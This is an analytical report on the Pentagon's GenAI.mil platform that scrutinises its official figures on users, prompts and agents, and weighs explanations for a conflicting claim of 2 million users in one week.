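# GenAI.mil and the Pentagon's report of 2 million users in one week

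## What GenAI.mil is and what was said about its users

GenAI.mil is a website through which the US Department of Defense gives its personnel access to commercial artificial intelligence (AI) models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one model, Google's Gemini, and since 31 August 2026 it has also offered versions of ChatGPT and Grok. More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible to use it. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, so most official documents about the platform use "War Department". A formal change of name needs an act of Congress.

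On 24 September 2026, Nextgov, a news site that covers government technology, and its sister site Defense One published *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The article attributed the figure to a "top DOD official", identified in the summary beneath the headline as the Pentagon's top AI officer, who had also argued against a slowdown in AI development. GenAI.mil was less than ten months old at the time. About 3 million people were eligible to use it, so 2 million users would be about two-thirds of them.

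The officer is almost certainly Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. Two weeks earlier, The Next Web had called him the Pentagon's most senior AI official in *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026). Stanley may have given the number on 22 September, when he spoke at DefenseTalks, a conference held in the right week. But Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported his remarks there without any weekly count. The user total in that story came from another official, James Mazol, who said that 1.7 million people had used the platform. That is less than Stanley's 2 million, though the number of people who have ever used the platform should be larger than the number who used it in one week.

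Graham's headline and summary also don't specify which week. The phrase "more than 2 million users in one week" is a headline writer's paraphrase, not a quotation, so Stanley may have spoken of people, accounts or log-ins.

### Who runs the platform

Stanley heads the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the department's AI programs. The abbreviation CDAO is used for both the office and its chief. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Stanley's appointment in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. Stanley is an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

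Official accounts differ slightly on who built GenAI.mil, but they are compatible because both groups they credit were part of the department's research and engineering office by the time of the launch. CDAO's press release for the launch, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), credits the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, while a timeline on CDAO's website lists the launch among CDAO's own achievements. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had moved CDAO into research and engineering in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) quotes Feinberg's memo as saying the move was meant to implement a White House directive to "drive AI adoption" in the department.

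Stanley's office answers to the under secretary for research and engineering, and Mazol is that under secretary's deputy. So both men were reporting on the success of a product that their own organization had built and had a mandate to get people to use. That is a good reason to want to know how the department defines a user, though not a reason to think the user figures are false.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and by late November CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not reflect a technical change. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Stanley still oversaw the office and had promised that existing programs would continue without interruption. Vincent also found that the office had removed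 most of its leadership listings from its public website, leaving only Stanley and the principal deputy.

GenAI.mil is mostly for desk work. Palantir built the office's other well-known product, the Maven Smart System, for command and control and for combining intelligence.

### What a user can do with it

The models on the site are generative AI, which is software trained on very large amounts of existing material to produce new text, computer code or images. The user types a request, or prompt, in ordinary language. At launch the site linked to one product, Gemini for Government. It now offers three separate products, so a user can get "a first, second and third opinion", as Lopez put it in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

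Many of the products' features are also in their consumer versions. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists chat, file uploads, answers drawn from the user's documents or the web, saved chat histories and "deep research", in which a model runs many searches and writes up what it finds. ChatGPT Mil, the department's version of OpenAI's chatbot, adds projects, which keep related files and conversations together, and custom GPTs, which are copies of the chatbot with standing instructions from the user. Grok for Government, from Starshield AI, has a fast mode, an expert mode that computes for longer, and "playbooks" that a team can save and reuse.

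Users can also build agents, which on GenAI.mil are assistants that a user sets up in plain language, without programming, to carry out a particular repeated task. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, Vincent (2026) reports the example of filling out travel forms, given by a person familiar with OpenAI's work. In the AI industry, "agent" usually means a system that works through a long job with little supervision, so an assistant for travel forms may be useful without being an agent in that sense.

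Every product on GenAI.mil can hallucinate, which means giving a fluent but false answer. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation of the text at each step, so an invented regulation number can read as smoothly as a real one. The site's main remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model then writes its answer from them. If a civilian employee asks how much unused leave carries over into the next year, a model without retrieval relies on what it retained from training about leave rules, which may be out of date or concern another agency. Web grounding is the same procedure with a search engine in place of the document collection. Gemini for Government uses Google's search engine.

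One such collection is in GAMECHANGER, an older department search tool that holds more than 50,000 defense policy documents. In June 2026, CDAO announced that it was integrating the tool's data into GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. This may matter more than a third chatbot to a workforce that spends much of its time finding out which instruction applies to what.

In the launch release, CDAO officials wrote that retrieval and web grounding "ensure outputs are reliable" and dramatically reduce the risk of hallucination. The first claim is too strong, because a search can return the wrong document or a superseded one, and a model can misread the right one. The second is plausible, though the release contains no error rate to support it. Retrieval can still help users catch errors if they check the answers against the retrieved sources.

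### What information users may enter

The department cleared all three products for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that is not secret but that officials may not freely release, such as personnel records or some contract and technical data. Much ordinary military paperwork is CUI, and staff may not paste it into a public chatbot. Without the clearance, they could use GenAI.mil only for questions that contained nothing sensitive.

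The department assigns cloud services Impact Levels based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The products on GenAI.mil are cleared at Impact Level 5 (IL5), which Vincent describes as the highest authorization for services that store and process sensitive unclassified data. Secret and top secret material must be kept on separate networks, where the department plans to offer similar models.

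In the launch release, CDAO called the tools "secure for operational use" based on their CUI and IL5 certifications. Both certifications cover data protection, not accuracy, so an IL5 service can keep a personnel file safe from outsiders and still summarize it wrongly.

### The launch and the new models

Hegseth introduced the site on 9 December 2025 in an email telling the whole workforce to start using it at once. He wrote that it was live that day "on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors". Fortune (2026), drawing on earlier reporting by the defense news site DefenseScoop, described a hasty rollout in which workers saw a pop-up on launch day and some had heard nothing of the plan. According to an article on the website of Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas, posters around the Pentagon and Hegseth's email then settled doubts about whether the tool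 was legitimate. Visitors to the site found Gemini for Government under a green banner, along with free training. By April 2026, all five services in the department (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) had made GenAI.mil their preferred generative AI system, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

The second and third models took longer to arrive than officials had suggested. The department announced a partnership with OpenAI two months after the launch, in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* (War Department). In mid-June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a date that slipped by about eight weeks. ChatGPT Mil arrived on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) called months of security testing. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's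 GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) confirmed that it was available for work with CUI from the start. Grok for Government joined the same day. Officials had also promised Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over the terms of military use kept it off the site.

Graham's story appeared a little over three weeks after 31 August. If Stanley's week fell in September, it came just after the department had added ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, to the site and promoted it with press releases and new training sessions. Many people would have logged in to try it, which could have raised that week's count well above the usual level. ChatGPT may also have attracted people who had not liked Gemini and who then kept using the site. A single week's total is not enough to separate these explanations, and neither applies if the week was in August or earlier.

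### What a weekly count can show

Officials and reporters have used several kinds of user count for GenAI.mil, and the differences are large. Cumulative users are everyone who has used the site since it opened. That total can never fall, because it still includes someone who tried Gemini in December and never came back. Weekly and daily users are the people who used the site at least once in a given week or day. If Graham's headline is right, Stanley's figure is a weekly one, which makes it more informative than a cumulative total of the same size. Two million weekly users would mean that the platform had spread far beyond enthusiasts and that access worked across most of a very large and scattered organization.

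The weekly figure of 2 million doesn't measure how heavily those people used the site. The average number of daily users depends on how many days each person logged in. Leaving weekends aside, it could range from 400,000, if each person came on only one day, to 2 million, if everyone came every day. On any given day, a person may have sent one prompt or a hundred.

One week's figure also can't show whether people return. Two weeks with 2 million users each would show a little, because only 3 million people are eligible and at least 1 million of them would have to have used it in both weeks. But Graham's headline covers one week, and officials may well have picked it because usage was high.

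The total also depends on what the department counts as use. It might or might not include someone who opens the site and leaves without typing anything. Since 31 August, the site has led to three products. If each keeps its own list of users and officials add the lists together, anyone who tried all three counts three times. There is no evidence that the department made this mistake, but it is easy to make, and it would inflate the total most in the weeks after new models arrived.

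Even a perfect count of users would not measure whether the site helped them. The weekly total would include both an officer who saved an afternoon by using the model to summarize a policy and one who lost an afternoon searching for a nonexistent regulation cited in its output.

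## Whether the official user counts agree

The department's counts of GenAI.mil users from January to August 2026 are reasonably consistent, but its two counts from September conflict. James Mazol said 1.7 million people had ever used the site, while Cameron Stanley said 2 million had used it in a single week. These cannot both have been current counts of people. Mazol's number was probably out of date, because officials had been giving it since the end of June. Stanley's is still hard to accept as a weekly count, because nearly everyone who had ever tried the site would have had to use it in the same seven days, unless it had just gained new users at about its launch pace.

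### Three measures of use

Daily, weekly and cumulative user counts each include a person only once, however often that person logs in during the period. The three counts can still differ widely for the same workforce.

In an invented office of ten people, eight try the site in the first week. In the second week, two of the eight use it every working day, three use it on one day each, and the other three don't come back. At the end of that week, the office has eight cumulative users and five weekly users. It averages 2.6 daily users, because two people using the site on five days and three using it on one day each make 13 person-days over five days. A manager could truthfully report that 80%, 50% or 26% of the office uses the site. In a workforce of 3 million, the same habits would give 2.4 million cumulative users, 1.5 million weekly users and 780,000 daily users.

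A count of people can't exceed the workforce by much, but a count of visits can, because it includes every login. If the two regulars log in every morning and again every afternoon, there are 23 visits in the second week, which is more than the number of people who work in the office.

Everyone who used the site on Tuesday also used it that week, and everyone who used it that week has used it at some time. So, with the cumulative count taken at the end of the week:

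daily users ≤ weekly users ≤ cumulative users

Weekly users equal cumulative users only if everyone who ever tried the site used it that week. This assumes that both figures are counts of people, made in the same way.

### The counts from January to September

Nearly all the official numbers are cumulative. The earliest milestone comes from Google Cloud, the supplier of Gemini, which wrote that the site passed one million unique users "in just over one month", which means mid-January. On 2 February an unnamed Pentagon official put the total to date at 1.1 million "unique users", according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. In April Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the research and engineering office, told a conference that the site had more than 1.2 million discrete users, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create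 100K agents*. "Unique" and "discrete" both mean that each person counts once.

The department's own releases have the plainest wording. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, issued on 1 May, puts the number of personnel who "have used the platform" at over 1.3 million. On 23 June, CDAO (2026) announced the transfer of its GAMECHANGER policy search tool and used almost the same sentence, but with the number raised to 1.6 million. CDAO repeated that number in a revised release three days later. So someone was updating the figure between announcements, at least until June.

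In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users. On 30 June he gave a new total at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported it as just under 1.7 million, and Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, as 1.7 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported that the department also gave 1.7 million when it added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August.

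Stanley and Mazol both report to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael told a special operations conference in May that the department had about 1.5 million AI users, according to ExecutiveGov. He gave 1.5 million again on 12 June, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the count | Number and wording | Type of count | Source |
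|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | Google | More than 1 million "unique users" | Cumulative | Google Cloud |
| 2 February | Unnamed Pentagon official | "1.1 million unique users" | Cumulative | DefenseScoop |
| 9 February | Department release | "surpassed one million unique users" | Cumulative | War Department |
| 23 April | Jacob Glassman | More than 1.2 million discrete users | Cumulative | DefenseScoop |
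| 1 May | Department release | Over 1.3 million "have used the platform" | Cumulative | War Department |
| 14 May | Cameron Stanley | "over 1.2 million users" | Probably cumulative | Stanley |
| By 22 May | Emil Michael | About 1.5 million AI users | Unclear | ExecutiveGov |
| By 22 May | Research and engineering office, on LinkedIn | 1.3 million users | Probably cumulative | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June | Emil Michael | 1.5 million "using AI every day" | Daily in wording, cumulative in size | DefenseScoop |
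| 23 June | CDAO release | Over 1.6 million "have used GenAI.mil" | Cumulative | CDAO |
| 30 June | Cameron Stanley | Almost 1.7 million users | Probably cumulative | Kelley |
| 31 August | Department | 1.7 million users | Probably cumulative | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| 22 September | James Mazol | 1.7 million "have used GenAI.mil" | Cumulative | Harper |
| Reported 24 September | Top AI officer (Stanley) | More than 2 million users in one week | Weekly, according to the headline | Graham |

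Officials do not appear to have given a newer count by early December 2026.

The May counts differ from one another by as much as the September ones. Stanley's testimony gave 1.2 million, and Michael gave 1.5 million about a week later, while CDO Magazine reported a LinkedIn post from Michael's own office that gave 1.3 million. Stanley's "over 1.2 million" is technically true of 1.35 million, but it was two weeks behind the department's own release. Officials usually prepare written testimony well before the hearing, which may be the whole explanation.

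Michael's May figure is harder to explain. If the total rose steadily from 1.3 million on 1 May to 1.6 million on 23 June, it was about 1.4 million when he spoke. He may have rounded up. He may also have counted users of every AI tool in the department, since ExecutiveGov describes the number as the department's "AI user base" and the Army had kept its older models available alongside GenAI.mil.

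At the same steady rise, the cumulative count would have reached 1.54 million by 12 June, so Michael's second figure of 1.5 million matches the cumulative series, even though he spoke of people using AI every day. Three days later, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million "daily users". That figure was almost certainly cumulative, and Michael's phrasing contributed to the confusion.

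### How fast the total grew

In the 55 days from the launch to 2 February, the site gained 1.1 million users, or about 20,000 a day. Over the next five months it gained another 600,000, or about 4,000 a day.

Most of that slowdown came early. If the site reached its first million on about 13 January, it had been gaining nearly 29,000 people a day until then. It gained only 100,000 more in the 20 days to 2 February, or about 5,000 a day. A slowdown like this is roughly what one would expect when a department puts a tool on every desktop and tells everyone to start using it at once. People who are curious or who follow the instruction log in during the first weeks, and after that the total grows only as others find a reason to try it.

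Growth also sped up during the spring, which the average of 4,000 a day doesn't show. Between 2 February and 23 April the total rose from 1.1 million to a little over 1.2 million, or somewhat more than 1,000 people a day. From then until 30 June the rate was about 7,000 a day. Part of that acceleration may reflect an outdated count, because Glassman gave his figure only eight days before the department reported 1.3 million and may have been quoting one from earlier in April. Officials rounded all the figures behind these rates to the nearest 100,000, and over a few weeks the rounding error can be as large as the growth.

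### The conflict between 1.7 million and 2 million

If 2 million people used the site in Stanley's week, at least 2 million had used it by the end of that week, and Mazol's 1.7 million would be at least 300,000 too low. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because a speaker might round 1.74 million down to 1.7 million but wouldn't round 2 million down that far.

The difference in dates doesn't explain the discrepancy either. If Mazol was right on 22 September and Stanley's week ended a day later, just before Graham's story, at least 300,000 people would have had to use the site for the first time in about a day, ten times the pace of the first month. If Stanley's week was earlier in September or in August, the cumulative total must already have passed 2 million when Mazol spoke, because a cumulative total cannot fall.

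Mazol used a workforce of 3 million and Michael used 3.5 million, but this difference does not explain the conflict between the two user counts.

### Whether Mazol used an old number

The record supports this explanation well. Officials gave the total as about 1.7 million on 30 June, 31 August and 22 September. If all three figures were current, the site gained at most about 90,000 users in those twelve weeks, even allowing for generous rounding. That is about 1,000 a day, after two months in which it had been gaining several thousand a day. Having ChatGPT on the site for three weeks would also have made almost no difference to the total.

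More likely, officials stopped updating the number in speeches and press material. The department had published an outdated count before. Its 9 February release celebrated passing one million users, a week after an official had told a reporter the count was 1.1 million. Mazol gave the 1.7 million figure at a conference, where he compared it with the number of AI users at the start of the administration. Michael had used the same before-and-after comparison in May and June, and officials may keep repeating such a comparison without updating the figure.

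If the site kept gaining 4,000 people a day after 30 June, the total passed 2 million around 13 September and was about 2.04 million on the day Mazol spoke. At the faster rate of May and June, it was nearer 2.3 million. Neither total would contradict Stanley's figure. But 2 million weekly users would be 98% of everyone who had ever used the site, or 87% at the faster rate. Both shares are very high for a group that includes everyone who tried the site once in December.

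### What a weekly count of 2 million would require

The cumulative total equals the weekly count divided by the share of all users who used the site that week. That share includes people who used it for the first time that week. The table applies this formula to exactly 2 million weekly users.

| Share of all users who came that week | Cumulative users | As a share of 3 million staff | As a share of 3.5 million staff |
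|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 million | 67% | 57% |
| 80% | 2.5 million | 83% | 71% |
| 67% | 3.0 million | 100% | 86% |
| 60% | 3.3 million | 111% | 95% |
| 50% | 4.0 million | 133% | 114% |

If 60% of all users came in that week, 3.3 million people would have used GenAI.mil since it opened. That is more than the workforce that most officials cite and 95% of the larger one that Michael cites. The cumulative total can exceed the size of the workforce, because it still includes people who have left the department, while their replacements become eligible. Over ten months, more than 3 million different people had the chance to log in. But a total close to the whole workforce is still implausible. Glassman told DefenseScoop that use might never reach 100%, because the department employs many mechanics and others who don't spend the day at a computer.

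If Stanley's number counts people, then probably about 80% or more of all past users used GenAI.mil in one week. Mazol put the number who use generative AI nearly every day at about half a million. The other 1.5 million would have to be less frequent users who all used it in the same week.

### Whether the new models brought a rush

The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August could have attracted new users and brought back people who had stopped using the site. If the department's figure of 1.7 million was correct on 31 August, the site needed 300,000 new users by 23 September to reach 2 million, or about 13,000 a day. That is plausible, because the site had added users faster during its launch and more than a million eligible people had still never used it. But if the cumulative total was exactly 2 million, everyone who had ever used the site, including anyone who had since retired, would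 have had to use it in Stanley's week.

If a more believable 80% of all users to date were active that week, the cumulative total would have to be 2.5 million. Reaching that from 1.7 million would take 800,000 new users in 23 days, or about 35,000 a day, which is faster than in the first month. If the end-of-August figure of 1.7 million was already two months old and the real total by then was about 1.95 million, the site would have needed about 24,000 new users a day, which is close to the launch pace.

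This is possible for a product as well known as ChatGPT. But it would mean Mazol was off by 800,000 people on the main measure of a program his own organization runs, three weeks into its biggest influx since launch. The "explosion" in use that he described was the rise to 1.7 million since the start of the administration. The only published count that shows a rush in September is the one the rush is supposed to explain.

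### Whether the 2 million are visits, accounts or repeated names

If the 2 million figure counts visits, it is compatible with 1.7 million cumulative users. If half a million people log in on each of five working days, they make 2.5 million visits a week. Occasional users and repeat logins would add to that, so weekly visits should be well above 2 million. If anything, this counts against the visits explanation, because an official who wanted an impressive number could have cited a larger one. Stanley could still have been citing visits in a quiet week or using a narrower definition of a visit.

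Duplicate accounts are less likely to explain the whole gap. Some people, such as civilian employees who are also reservists, have two roles and may have an account for each. But it would take at least 300,000 duplicate accounts in one week to get from Mazol's number to Stanley's, and more after allowing for past users who didn't use GenAI.mil that week.

Officials may have added together the user lists of the three products and so counted some people more than once. If 1.2 million people used the site in the week, and 800,000 of them used two products or 400,000 used all three, the three lists would add up to 2 million. A weekly count of 1.2 million would be about 59% of a cumulative total of 2.04 million, which is high but much easier to believe than the 98% implied by 2 million weekly users. This explanation requires Stanley's week to be after 31 August and officials to have added the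 lists together. The only reason to suspect that they added them is that it would reconcile the figures.

### Whether the 2 million is a cumulative total

Stanley may have said something like "we passed 2 million users this week", meaning that the cumulative total reached 2 million that week. The timing fits well, because a steady 4,000 new users a day after 30 June would have brought the total to 2 million in mid-September. This reading requires only that Mazol's number was out of date, for which there is already good evidence, and not a rush of users, duplicate names or unusual loyalty among past users. Constantin's "daily users" in June show how easily the type of count can change between a speech and an article.

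The wording of the September headline suggests that Stanley said something about a week. Kelley's July story, for the same two news sites, had a headline that gave the number of users without a time period. The editors could have updated that headline with the new number, but they wrote "in one week" instead. Stanley may have meant that 2 million people used GenAI.mil within a week, or that the total number of users reached 2 million that week.

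The simplest explanation for Stanley's figure is that it is a cumulative total, and the next most likely is that it counts some people more than once. Both explanations are conjecture. The record supports only the point about Mazol, that 1.7 million was an old number by late September. If that is right, more than 2 million people have probably used GenAI.mil, because ordinary growth would have brought the total that high. It remains doubtful that 2 million people used it in one week.

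### Two totals for the workforce

Officials also disagree about how many people could use the site. In its February release, the War Department offered ChatGPT to "all 3 million Department personnel", and Mazol used the same total in September. Michael, Mazol's superior, said 3.5 million in June. Stanley's count of 2 million users is 67% of the smaller total and 57% of the larger one. Mazol's count of 1.7 million out of 3 million is also 57%.

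Michael did not explain the extra half-million. His total lowered his own June result from 50% to 43%, so it doesn't look like an attempt to flatter the program. The two totals may treat contractors differently. Vincent includes them in a figure of "more than 3 million", while Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a workforce of 3 million service members and civilians. If the department counts contractors as users but not as part of the workforce, the share of staff using the site would be too high.

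The Coast Guard creates the same problem on a smaller scale. It belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, but DefenseScoop reported that its members have direct access to GenAI.mil on their government devices. They may therefore be counted as users but not as part of the Defense Department's workforce. The Coast Guard is far too small to explain a difference of half a million.

### What the department has not published

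The department has published neither a definition of a user nor a time series, and the wording in the table varies from one official to the next. The counts come from speeches, testimony, press releases and answers to reporters, and officials chose when to give each one. A weekly series on a fixed definition would show whether September was a spike or a new normal level. Even the cumulative total at the end of Stanley's week would help a great deal. If it was 2.1 million, he was almost certainly not counting different people in a single week. If it was 2.8 million, his figure could mean that 2 million different people used GenAI.mil that week, and Mazol's figure was badly out of date.

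The department has not published a breakdown by service either, though one would be more informative than the total. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil was the mandated platform for everyone in the Department of the Navy, while the Army let its people keep using older models as well. If sailors use the site much more than soldiers do, the mandate may be responsible. If soldiers use it just as much despite having alternatives, that would be better evidence that people find it useful. The department must have some of this information, since counting unique users requires a way to tell them apart.

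## Records of prompts, daily use and agents

Most people who have tried GenAI.mil appear to use it lightly. In roughly its first six months, the site received about 77 million prompts, or two to three a week for each person who had joined. That is too few for 1.5 million people to have been using AI "every day", as Emil Michael said in June. James Mazol's September estimate of half a million near-daily users is more plausible, but it is also hard to reconcile with the number of prompts unless use grew a lot over the summer.

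### The claim of daily use

Michael made his remark on 12 June 2026 at *Winning the Innovation Competition*, an event on military technology held by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. The number he gave for people using the site "every day" was probably the number who had ever used it.

Reporters handled the remark differently. DefenseScoop wrote in its headline only that 1.5 million people "use" GenAI.mil, and quoted "every day" further down. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that about 43% of the department's employees were using AI, without saying how often. Constantin's "1.5 million daily users" was a fair reading of what Michael said, but the same article reported that ChatGPT and Grok were already on the site, eleven weeks before they were added.

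Marketing has since repeated the mistake of describing cumulative users as daily users. *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, a Google-sponsored page on Defense One, claims "1.7 million daily users", but 1.7 million is the newer cumulative total.

The phrase "active users" has the same problem but is vaguer. Software companies normally use it for people who have used a product recently, such as in the past month. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that Gavin Kliger, the department's chief data officer, said in April that more than 1.3 million people were actively using the platform. In August Joshua Marcuse, a director at Google's public sector business, wrote of 1.7 million "active users" in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS. Both numbers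 match the totals that officials were giving for everyone who had ever used the site, so "active" does not seem to narrow the count.

### Prompts per person

Prompt counts are a better guide to how heavily people use the site. In its June release, CDAO said more than 1.6 million people had sent "tens of millions of prompts" in the 28 weeks since the site opened. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million, each person had sent an average of 12 to 56 prompts, or about half a prompt to two prompts a week.

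Other figures narrow that range. Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents* gave a figure of 40 million prompts for early March. CDO Magazine took a figure of 57 million from the research and engineering office's LinkedIn post. The highest count, more than 77 million, is in *GenAI.mil*, a Google-sponsored article on the website of AFCEA, a military communications association. The article attributes the figure to a June statement by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

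| Date in 2026 | Prompts so far | Documents so far | Users, according to the same source | Prompts per user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 40 million | More than 4 million | 1.2 million | 33 | Engadget |
| By 22 May | More than 57 million | Over 6.9 million | 1.3 million | 44 | CDO Magazine |
| June | More than 77 million | Not given | More than 1.3 million | 59 | AFCEA |
| 23 June | "Tens of millions" | Not given | Over 1.6 million | 12 to 56 | CDAO |
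| 13 August | Not given | About 11 million | 1.7 million | Not known | CNAS |

The May figures were probably already out of date. The LinkedIn post also gave 870,000 agent sessions (single uses of an agent), but Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) had already reported 1.1 million for mid-April. Hegseth's user count was out of date too, since the department had given 1.3 million on 1 May. Dividing 77 million prompts by CDAO's 1.6 million users gives 48 prompts per user, or 1.7 a week.

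That average is a little too low, because many of the 1.6 million had joined only recently. The official cumulative counts imply that the number of people who had joined averaged about 1.15 million over the 28 weeks. Dividing by that number gives 2.4 prompts a week, which is still light use.

Michael's claim implies far more prompts than were recorded. If 1.5 million people sent just one prompt each working day, they would send 7.5 million a week. Between 10 March and Hegseth's remarks in June, at least twelve weeks later, the total number of prompts rose by 37 million, which is at most about 3.1 million a week. A person can use the site without sending a prompt, for example by rereading an old chat, and Michael spoke of "AI" rather than GenAI.mil alone, but neither point comes close to explaining a gap of more than 4 million prompts a week.

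Weekly prompts also did not increase as the number of users grew. They averaged 3.1 million in the first three months and between 2.3 and 3.1 million after that, depending on when in June Hegseth spoke, while the cumulative user total rose by about a third. Either the later users used the site less or some of the early ones stopped using it. Document uploads held steady or rose. They averaged about 310,000 a week until March, and Marcuse's August figure implies between 310,000 and 440,000 a week since then.

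Prompts are a poor measure of work because they ask for different amounts of it. One may ask for a summary of a 200-page regulation, and the next may only ask for a shorter version. People often need several prompts to finish one task, so 2.4 prompts a week could mean a single task a week or less. The average also doesn't show how unevenly people use the site. A small group could be sending most of the prompts while a much larger group sends almost none.

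### Half a million power users

Mazol's estimate suggests that use is uneven. Harper reports that Mazol told the DefenseTalks conference in September that about half a million of the 1.7 million people who had used the platform were "power users" who "seem to be using generative AI pretty much every day" in their jobs. That is about 29% of those users and 17% of a workforce of 3 million.

It is also hard to reconcile with Michael's claim. If 1.5 million people had used AI every day in June, two-thirds of them would have had to stop using it daily by September, and no official has described such a drop.

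Mazol hedged his estimate with "I would say" and "seem", and he gave no threshold for a power user. The spring prompt counts are also a reason to be careful with the estimate. Half a million people sending one prompt each working day would send 2.5 million a week, close to the site's average weekly total before late June. People who rely on a chatbot for their jobs would presumably send more. At five a day, they would send 12.5 million a week, at least four times the spring rate.

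Use may have grown that much since the newest prompt count, which dates from June. ChatGPT and Grok joined the site three weeks before Mazol spoke. The department may also count prompts narrowly. Engadget's figure was for "unique" prompts, a measure that could leave out repeated requests or count a whole conversation as one prompt. The estimate is plausible but untested without a September prompt count, and it was probably too high for the spring.

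If Mazol's figure of half a million power users is right, most of them taught themselves. In June, Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop. Even if all 50,000 became power users, they would make up a tenth of Mazol's figure.

Heavy use has a drawback for the department, because every answer takes computing power. At the same conference, Harper reported, Cameron Stanley said the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wanted to cut the cost of inference, the computing a model does each time it answers, by matching the size of the model to the task. He was describing an industry-wide shortage, so his remark doesn't show that GenAI.mil was overloaded.

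Marcuse wrote that the department's usage statistics "would be the envy of the top of the Fortune 500". He gave numbers for the people the site has reached, the agents they have made and the documents they have processed, but not for how often each person comes back. The figures that Rogelberg collected from other workplaces don't show whether he is right. A Census Bureau survey found that 19.5% of companies were using AI in May 2026, as were 36.1% of establishments with more than 250 employees. The survey counted employers, so the whole department would count as a single "yes", and the results can't be compared with the share of staff who use AI.

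A survey of workers by WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, is more relevant. In its April report, more than half of respondents had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand, and only 9% trusted AI with complex tasks. The comparison is loose, because someone who bypassed a tool once may still use it daily. But it fits a pattern in which many people have AI at work and a minority use it regularly. By that standard, half a million near-daily users out of 1.7 million would be an ordinary result, and a respectable one for a tool less than ten months old.

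### How users build agents

Users build agents with Agent Designer, which Google added to GenAI.mil on 10 March 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). The tool works on the unclassified network. Michael said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that the department was starting there "because that's where most of the users are".

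Suppose an office has to write award nominations every month. Someone there describes the job to Agent Designer in ordinary language. The tool works through the request and then writes any code the agent needs, a process programmers call "vibe-coding". The agent can also take in data from several sources, and its maker can share it with colleagues at once, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. After that, anyone writing a nomination gives the agent the facts about the nominee and checks its draft.

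Agents take little effort to make, so a large number of them is less impressive than it sounds. A person who makes three versions of the same assistant before getting it right may add three to the total. Users can also choose from ready-made agents. Engadget counted eight at the launch.

### How many agents people use

Officials have given figures for agents "built" and agents "deployed" without defining either term. Building an agent presumably means creating and saving it. Deploying one could mean the same thing or making it available to other people. No official has said how many agents people use regularly.

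The numbers vary widely. The highest comes from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, another Google-sponsored page.

| Date in 2026 | Number of agents | Description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week after launch | Over 40,000 | Created | Defense One |
| Mid-April | Over 103,000 | Built | Breaking Defense |
| 23 April | 100,000 | Built | DefenseScoop |
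| 1 May | "Hundreds of thousands" | Deployed | War Department |
| 14 May | Over 60,000 | Deployed | Stanley |
| 23 June | "Hundreds of thousands" | Deployed | CDAO |
| 13 August | 100,000 | Created | CNAS |
| Undated | More than half a million | Deployed | Defense One |

Stanley's figure of 60,000 agents looks low, since his own department had announced hundreds of thousands two weeks earlier. He may have counted only agents that their makers had shared, or only those from what he called the platform's "Agent Factory". More likely, the number was out of date, like the user count in the same testimony. The agent total would have passed 60,000 in late March, which fits his statement that more than 30,000 people had been trained, not far above the 26,000 that Engadget had reported in early March.

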